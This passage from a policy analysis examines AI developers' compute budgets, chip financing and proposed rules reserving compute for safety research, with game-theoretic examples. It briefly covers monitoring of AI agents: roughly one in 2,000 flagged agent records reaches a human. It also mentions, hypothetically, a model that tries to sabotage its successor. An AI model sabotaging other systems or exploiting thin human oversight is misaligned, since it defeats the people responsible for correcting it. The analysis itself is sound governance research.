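Developers' budgets have grown too quickly to count as fixed over several years. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion of the same quarter in 2025, which Gan points out is a doubling every six months. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about fourfold each year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 total.

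Revenue pays for part of this. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* cites media reports of $16.8 billion in the third. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. At the first half's rate of spending, that would have paid for more than seven years of compute.

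Borrowing has brought in more money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to infrastructure for Anthropic. About $34.5 billion is for Google-designed chips (TPUs), and $15.2 billion is for five data centres. When Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, its annualized revenue was under $9 billion.

Lenders were willing to finance this partly because larger companies took on some of the risk. In the chip deal, a separate company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the systems, covers most of the lenders' losses. The main block of debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75 percent interest, while the debt without it pays 8.5 percent. (Part of that gap exists because the supported lenders also get their money back first.)

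Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, but by late October there were signs that it might become one. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a global sell-off in AI shares, rising borrowing costs and a fall in some investors' valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

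Money borrowed this way is also restricted to buying chips or building data centres, so it can't pay a safety researcher's salary. Once the chips are running, Anthropic can use them for safety, capability or customers. The loan therefore enlarges the budget without determining how Anthropic divides it.

### Fixed for months, growing for years

Anthropic told investors that it buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that its capacity did not vary with demand within a period. When demand surged, the company earned more from the same chips. Tom's Hardware reports that its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

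New loans also take time to become computing power. In the TPU deal, lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion of it by summer 2027.

A developer can get some compute sooner by paying more. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand outruns supply, usually at a higher cost per unit. In May 2026 it also agreed to rent compute from SpaceX, the parent of its rival xAI. The price was $1.25 billion a month, with capacity ramping up in May and June, according to SpaceX's registration statement (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deal included all of a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, or up to 30 percent of the compute Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025. Because the building and chips already existed, Anthropic could add this compute within weeks. By October the deal had grown to about $3.1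 billion a month at full delivery.

In the short run, Anthropic has a large stock of chips that it ordered long ago, and it can add to that stock at a rising price. This falls between a strictly fixed budget and the simplest purchased-input model, in which a developer can buy any amount at one price. A unit moved to safety still has an opportunity cost, but the developer may be able to rent a replacement if chips are available.

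Developers may not be able to buy enough computing capacity when several want it at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report on Anthropic's draft S-1. The hourly rental price of an AI chip had risen about 30 percent in 2026 by the time of Epoch AI's May estimate.

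The SpaceX deal also moved compute from one competitor to another, so it did not increase their combined budget. In the running example, if one developer rents 3 of its 10 units to the other, the two have 7 and 13 units. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises only from 76 to 77 percent, mainly because the developer with 13 units becomes more careful and is more likely to win. The example leaves out the rent, which the developer renting out its units might use to buy chips later.

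Leading developers can still gain compute without taking it from each other. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with a 20 percent share and their compute grew a third faster than the world's, they would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. From then on, one leading developer could expand quickly only if another expanded more slowly or the world built more chips. The fixed pool that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide among firms may therefore fit the early 2030s better than 2026.

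### Commitments that are hard to reverse

Long contracts also keep a budget from shrinking. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* reports about $417 billion in future minimum payments. The draft that the Wall Street Journal saw listed roughly $450 billion in agreements that Anthropic could not cancel. Tom's Hardware puts the total for the named deals at about $782–807 billion, but that includes maximum amounts, estimates and the SpaceX contract, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

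Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the chips. Using a chip for safety work adds little to the bill, so the main cost of that work on the chip is an opportunity cost, as in a fixed-budget model.

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, while its revenue and valuation were climbing. This growth looks more like what the purchased-input model predicts, which is that a developer buys more when the prize is bigger. The evidence is weak, because the growth in revenue also made borrowing easier and brought in customers whom Anthropic needed chips to serve.

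A mostly fixed stock of compute is therefore a good approximation for a race lasting a few months. It is less accurate for the 18-month takeoff in Gan's model, because a developer that ordered chips in the first months, in response to a rival's progress, could have some of them running before the takeoff ended.

If demand fell and revenue stalled, Anthropic could be short of money while holding chips that no customer wanted. Its customers mostly pay for what they use and could cut back quickly, while its own contracts run for years. Its five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once delivered, and the cash it held in June would cover about 15 months of that. Using the spare chips for safety would still have an opportunity cost in the race between developers, because capability researchers could use them too.

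### People and attention

Safety work also needs people, and developers publish much less about staff than about compute. No leading developer appears to publish a regular count of its safety researchers, and published research is a poor substitute for one. The forum post *how much of ai labs research is safety* compares the labs by their output and suggests that people judging only by recent work might rank Anthropic level with a competitor, despite Anthropic's reputation for safety. The post describes counting every publication equally as its biggest fault and suggests weighting preprints by the number of authors. Even a weighted count would miss work that a lab keeps private.

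A lack of money doesn't seem to keep these teams small, at least at Anthropic. At an assumed $1 million each per year, 1,000 more safety researchers would cost less per year than 1 percent of the cash the company held in June 2026. Either suitable people are scarce, or the company cannot absorb them quickly, or it prefers to use its managers' time and its chips for other things. An outside grant would do little about any of these.

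AI may ease the shortage of researchers. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. By the company's own rating, its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work, meaning they could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Where agents can do safety research, developers can get more of it done by buying compute, so a shortage of trained people matters less. Safety's share was higher in AI-run research, at 12 percent compared with 6 percent overall. This may be an early sign of that change, although one week's labels can't establish a trend.

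Supervision may then become the scarce resource. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human. It isn't clear from these figures whether the rest are harmless or whether people have time for only the most urgent cases. If people are short of time, more chips would add activity to supervise without adding human attention to supervise it.

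I think Anthropic's capability work in 2026 was limited more by compute than by people and attention, and that the reverse was probably true of its safety work. The evidence on capability work is fairly direct, since the company reported a shortage of chips and paid extra for more. I infer the claim about safety work from how little compute it used and how much cash the company had. If that inference is right, giving safety teams a larger share of chips would help less than the models predict, unless the teams could also hire people or use agents they trusted.

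### Evidence from airlines and workplaces

Studies of older industries offer better data on whether firms with more money are safer. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the finances and safety records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers. For instance, an airline short of cash might delay maintenance or cut training, which would save money immediately while the added risk went unnoticed.

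The result is a correlation. Bad management might make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe, even if extra money would not have made it safer. An earlier study, *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (Golbe, 1986), did not find clear evidence that less profitable carriers were less safe.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) comes closer to isolating the effect of money. In records from US workplaces, injury rates rose with firms' debt and after their cash flow fell, and declined after cash flow improved. The firms' market value also fell substantially as injury rates rose, which suggests that some firms short of cash were neglecting safety measures that would have been worth their cost to shareholders.

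These findings support one part of the fixed-budget account, that safety competes with other spending inside a firm and that a firm under financial pressure may cut it. The studies also suggest that a struggling developer deserves more concern than a rich one, since a company running out of cash may cut whatever work can wait.

But airlines do not usually use extra cash to fly aircraft that are harder to keep safe, whereas a racing developer may use it to build AI systems that are. If θ is high, the added danger can outweigh the added safety work. Studies that find fewer accidents at richer firms cannot rule this out, because nothing in the industries they cover corresponds to a high θ.

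Airlines and factories also have more reason than AI developers to prevent harm. Factory injuries mostly hurt the firm's own workers, who may leave, demand higher pay or claim compensation. Crashes kill an airline's own passengers and crew, destroy its aircraft and frighten away customers. Even these incentives did not prevent safety cuts when money was short. The victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be people who neither work for the developer nor buy from it. In the running example, each developer counts its own loss, D, but not the losses of people outside the race. Its safety spending could therefore fall far short of what the public would want, even if it had all the money it could use.

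Injuries and minor incidents in those industries also happen often enough for managers to notice when safety is slipping and for researchers to measure it. An AI developer might get similar feedback from security breaches or unreliable products, so the older studies are a better guide to those problems than to loss of control. If a catastrophe has never happened, a developer could cut the work meant to prevent it for years and see no change in its safety record.

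Finally, the older studies are about firms that lacked money, while the leading AI developers have mostly been short of chips. An airline with extra cash can carry out repairs it has put off. In mid-2026, Anthropic already had more cash than it could quickly turn into compute, so even with extra cash, it could have increased safety compute that month only by taking chips from another use.

Anthropic says it will publish its new measures regularly, which would allow a direct test. Suppose its research compute quadruples over a year and the safety share falls from 6 to 4.5 percent. Safety compute would then have tripled, which implies an elasticity of about 0.8. The elasticity in the running example is about 0.6 when budgets rise from 10 to 100 units. Changes in the labels, the prize or the number of rivals over the same year would make the result harder to interpret. To separate their effects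 from that of budget growth, researchers would need the same figures from several developers whose budgets grew at different rates.

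## Rules that reserve part of the budget for safety

If developers regularly published the share of their budgets that they spend on safety, a government or an industry agreement could set a minimum share. Developers would find this minimum harder to offset than a grant, because it would count all of their safety spending, including what they fund themselves.

### A minimum share in the running example

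Suppose D = 0, θ = 0, and a rule makes both developers put at least half of their 10 units into safety. The odds of winning stay even, the chance of survival rises from 76 to 83 percent, and each developer's payoff rises from 0.38 to 0.42 times the prize. The results are the same as when neither developer could use more than 5 units for capability.

If the rule covers only one developer, that developer's chance of winning falls to 43 percent and its payoff to 0.36. Its rival's payoff rises to 0.44 and its rival's safety spending from 3.22 units to 3.43. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer would accept a minimum for everyone but not for itself alone.

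A minimum has no effect on developers that already meet it, as both do at the higher stakes used earlier (V = 100 and D = 200).

When danger grows with capability, a minimum safety share also helps by limiting capability spending. If the odds of survival are s/x (θ = 1), two developers each choose a safety share of 67 percent, which gives a 67 percent chance of survival. A minimum share of 80 percent would raise that chance to 80 percent. Even if the extra safety spending achieved nothing, the chance would rise to 77 percent, because each developer would spend 2 units on capability instead of 3.33.

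### What the example leaves out

Slow work has no downside in the running example, so both developers would gain from raising the minimum until almost nothing was left for capability. This is no longer true if slow work has a downside.

The earlier variant, in which failure acts as a rival with 2 units in capability, gives a rough idea of the difference. Without a rule, each developer puts 3.05 units into safety and has a payoff of 0.33. The best common minimum is exactly half the budget, which raises each payoff to 0.35. A minimum above about 70 percent of the budget would leave both developers worse off than no rule. If finishing sooner also brought in revenue or saved lives, the best minimum would be lower.

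The example also assumes that the rule covers every developer. Suppose a third developer with 10 units joins the race and the 50 percent minimum doesn't apply to it. Compared with a three-way race without a rule, the minimum raises the chance of survival from 74 to 80 percent and the outsider's chance of winning from 33 to 41 percent. The two covered developers lose almost nothing, because their greater safety nearly makes up for their lower chance of winning. But with a minimum of 80 percent, their payoffs would fall from 0.25 to 0.17, and the chance of survival would reach only 82 percent because the outsider would win most of the time.

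This probably exaggerates the advantage of an outsider that learns from the developers it is chasing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. It concludes that restricting American developers' compute would use up part of the US lead but probably not all of it.

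### OpenAI's 20 percent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It also announced a new team to lead the work, headed by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received close to 20 percent. The team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests.

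Kahn's sources were anonymous and gave no figure for how much compute the team received, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. When Sutskever stopped working with the team, it lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its allocation. The 20 percent was never reserved in practice, since the team had to compete for chips like every other team.

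OpenAI could interpret the pledge in several ways. One source said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent at first with most of the compute in the final year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have delivered very little by May 2024 without breaking the pledge. The pledge also covered all of superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so other teams' work could have counted toward it.

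The pledge's most important words, "secured to date", limited it to the compute OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, perhaps including chips it had ordered but not received. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then after two years 20 percent of the original stock would be 1.25 percent of the total, and 5 percent of that stock would be 0.3 percent.

### One third of research budgets, or one quarter of all compute

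According to Gan, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The amount would grow with the R&D budget, which excludes what a company spends on serving customers. Work on ethical use would count toward the third, as would work on preventing catastrophes.

If "budget" means money, a developer could meet the target without giving safety teams much compute. For example, a company might spend $6 billion on research compute and $3 billion on research staff and other costs. It could spend the whole $3 billion, a third of its budget, on safety staff and use all its compute for capability research. A split this extreme is unlikely, but a company could still give safety a third of its money and less than a third of its compute.

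The AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 that the US government require frontier companies to "use a minimum fraction (e.g., 25%) of their compute for transparent safety research". Companies could instead donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. A second minimum would reserve 70 percent for external customers, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. These percentages are shares of a company's total compute, which grows as the company adds chips. Safety would receive about 83 percent of the compute left after serving customers, compared with the about 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic measured.

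The table applies each rule to an imaginary developer whose compute quadruples in a year. The developer starts with 100 units of compute, divided as in Gan's baseline into 50 for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. The rows for the one-third proposal treat compute as the whole budget.

| Rule | What the share is a share of | Safety compute now | Safety compute a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
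| OpenAI, 20% in each year | Compute secured at the start | 20 | 20 |
| OpenAI, 5% in each year | Compute secured at the start | 5 | 5 |
| Bengio and colleagues, one third | Current research compute | 18 | 73 |
| The same, if customers receive 70% | Current research compute | 10 | 40 |
| AI Futures Project, 25% | All current compute | 25 | 100 |

The 20 percent pledge and the one-third proposal require similar amounts of compute at first, but after a year the one-third proposal requires nearly four times as much. The one-third proposal and the 25 percent minimum both grow with the developer. If customers receive 70 percent of compute, however, the 25 percent minimum requires two and a half times as much as the one-third proposal.

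None of these rules sets a minimum share of staff, although safety work may be shorter of people than of chips.

### What counts as safety work

Gan notes that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one. But an enforcer also has to tell safety research from capability research, which is harder because some methods serve both purposes. For example, OpenAI's alignment work includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to train a model and makes it both more useful and better behaved.

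The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of this kind. In its projections, the 25 percent of compute reserved for safety helps capability as much as another 5 percent spent on it directly, which doubles the effective capability share from 5 to 10 percent. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, cutting the capability share from 50 percent to 5 would slow research to 32 percent of its former speed, or to 45 percent with the spillover from safety work.

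Developers may also deliberately mislabel capability work as safety work. In the running example with a 50 percent minimum, a developer that secretly relabels 1.57 units this way raises its payoff from 0.417 to 0.440, while its honest rival's payoff falls to 0.36. If both cheat, they end up where they were without the rule. If cheating were always detected, a fine worth 2.3 percent of the prize would remove the incentive to cheat. If an auditor caught only one cheat in ten, the fine would have to be ten times as large.

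The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results of all work done on the reserved compute, along with nearly all the code, to avoid having to classify every experiment. A company that used this compute for capability research would then fund all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. In the running example, if each developer's relabelled work adds as much to its rival's capability as to its own, the odds stay even and neither developer gains by relabelling. Auditors with wide access to the company would check that the published work was complete.

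If the reserved work must be published, companies might keep their best models and methods out of it to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals how a model is built, and ask the auditors for further exceptions. It would begin with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capability, and raise the figure once the arrangement worked. Alternatively, auditors could check unpublished safety work and estimate how much it helped the company's main models.

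Money honestly spent on safety can also produce little of it. A developer in the running example would want to use its reserved units well, because they help protect its prize and it can't move them to capability. But a real company might assign its least useful chips to safety, or give a small team more compute than it can use. If each developer reserved 5 units but got only 3.22 units' worth of useful work from them, survival would stay at 76 percent even though both complied fully. Publishing the work would at least let outside researchers judge it.

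### Minimum spending compared with a limit on risk

A government could instead limit the danger and let developers decide how much to spend. In the running example, requiring a survival probability of 83 percent has the same effect as requiring a 50 percent safety share, as long as both developers have 10 units. The two rules have different effects when the developers' budgets differ. With budgets of 20 and 5, a 50 percent share gives survival probabilities of 91 and 71 percent. To reach 83 percent, each developer must spend 5 units on safety, which is a quarter of the larger budget and all of the smaller one. The limit on risk therefore excludes the smaller developer, while the minimum share lets it compete, though with a more dangerous system.

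The two rules also have different effects when safety methods improve. If the price of safety work halves, a developer that must still spend half of its 10-unit budget on safety will buy 10 units of safety work, and its survival probability will reach 91 percent. A developer that must only reach a survival probability of 83 percent can do so by spending 2.5 units of its budget.

The AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk the best system if governments can run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would forecast each company's risk of existential catastrophe, and the government would enforce a limit on a weighted average of their estimates. Companies would then benefit from safety measures that don't count under a spending rule, such as choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor, or withdrawing a model that has tried to sabotage its successor.

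Those estimates would be much harder to check than a compute account. Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether an assessor was right, and companies would press assessors for favourable judgements. A government could also use vague estimates to punish a company it disliked, whereas a minimum share applies equally to every company. The AI Futures Project adds that a limit on near-term risk may do little to encourage long-term safety research.

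The period a risk limit covers matters as much as the percentage. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit averaging roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. If all three took exactly that risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe would be 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30 months. A monthly limit therefore allows more total risk if companies respond to it by slowing down, unless the government also lowers the limit.

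IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) proposes combining the two approaches. Under its definition of pacing, policymakers would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move resources from that research to serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. Companies would reserve nothing until they crossed a threshold, so the rule would cost little if the danger never appeared. But the extra safety work would start late, and in Gan's model earlier safety work protects more of the takeoff.

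### When a low minimum reduces safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a minimum safety standard can make a product less safe. In their model, a generalist builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Both can make the product safer, and they share its revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them, not a minimum share of spending.

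An example with invented figures shows how the standard backfires. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns the generalist and the specialist 2 each, and adding an amount of safety costs either firm the square of that amount. Without regulation, each firm adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2. Each firm earns 4 and spends 1, for a payoff of 3.

Now suppose the specialist must deliver a level of at least 1.6. If the generalist adds nothing, the specialist must supply the full 1.6 itself. It earns 3.2 and spends 2.56, which is still better than abandoning the product. The generalist earns 3.2 without spending anything, up from 3 before. The standard lowers safety from 2 to 1.6, even though the unregulated product already exceeded it.

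In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 makes the finished product less safe than it would be without regulation. Below 1.5, the generalist earns more by continuing to invest. Above 2, the product has to be safer than it was without regulation, provided the firms still make it. Laufer and colleagues show that a minimum can reduce safety only if, without regulation, the generalist invests something in safety and the specialist makes a profit. Otherwise, the generalist has no safety work to withdraw or the specialist has no profit to spend on replacing it. In their own numerical example, which has one generalist and three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe.

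Standards for both firms prevent the generalist from leaving the work to the specialist, and can benefit both. In the invented example, if the generalist must reach a level of 1.2 and the specialist must bring the product to 2.4, each earns 4.8 and spends 1.44, for a payoff of 3.36. Without regulation, each firm does too little safety work because it pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue.

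One objection is that these firms belong to a supply chain and aren't racing each other. The generalist can cut safety because another firm must finish the same product, whereas each developer in a race has to make its own system safe. This is why, in the running example, a minimum for one developer leads its rival to spend slightly more on safety.

A race is more like the supply chain when developers can use each other's safety work. Suppose one developer must spend 5 units on safety and publish the results, and its rival can use half of that work. The rival cuts its own safety spending to 1.72 units, but the published work adds 2.5, giving it 4.22 units of protection instead of 3.43. Overall survival rises from 80 to 82 percent, so the rule still doesn't backfire. But the publishing developer's payoff falls from 0.36 to 0.31 because its rival moves the units it saved into capability.

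The supply-chain result is still relevant to rules for products. AI developers sell models to companies that adapt them, and a weak standard that covers only medical or legal applications might encourage a developer to leave safety to its customers. The result is less relevant to loss of control, which could happen inside a developer's own data centres before any customer has the model.

### The White House Accord

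Besides leaving speed unlimited, the White House Accord of September 2026 sets neither a minimum share nor a limit on risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, one-page agreement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers:

- Companies monitor their models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats.
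- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- Outside auditors assess the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord has no formal means of enforcement. It also doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research or, as Gan points out, whether that compute should come from customers or from capability research. A company could comply by auditing its existing controls thoroughly while the share of its compute going to safety fell. But auditors already working inside the companies could later check how the companies divide their compute, if the companies began to keep the necessary records.

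After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House said the signatories had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim for their board committees to meet by then. The announced milestones include no minimum for safety spending.

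More proposals for compute shares appeared that autumn. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, which presents such disclosures as a first step towards pacing AI development. On 18 November it published the proposal *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.
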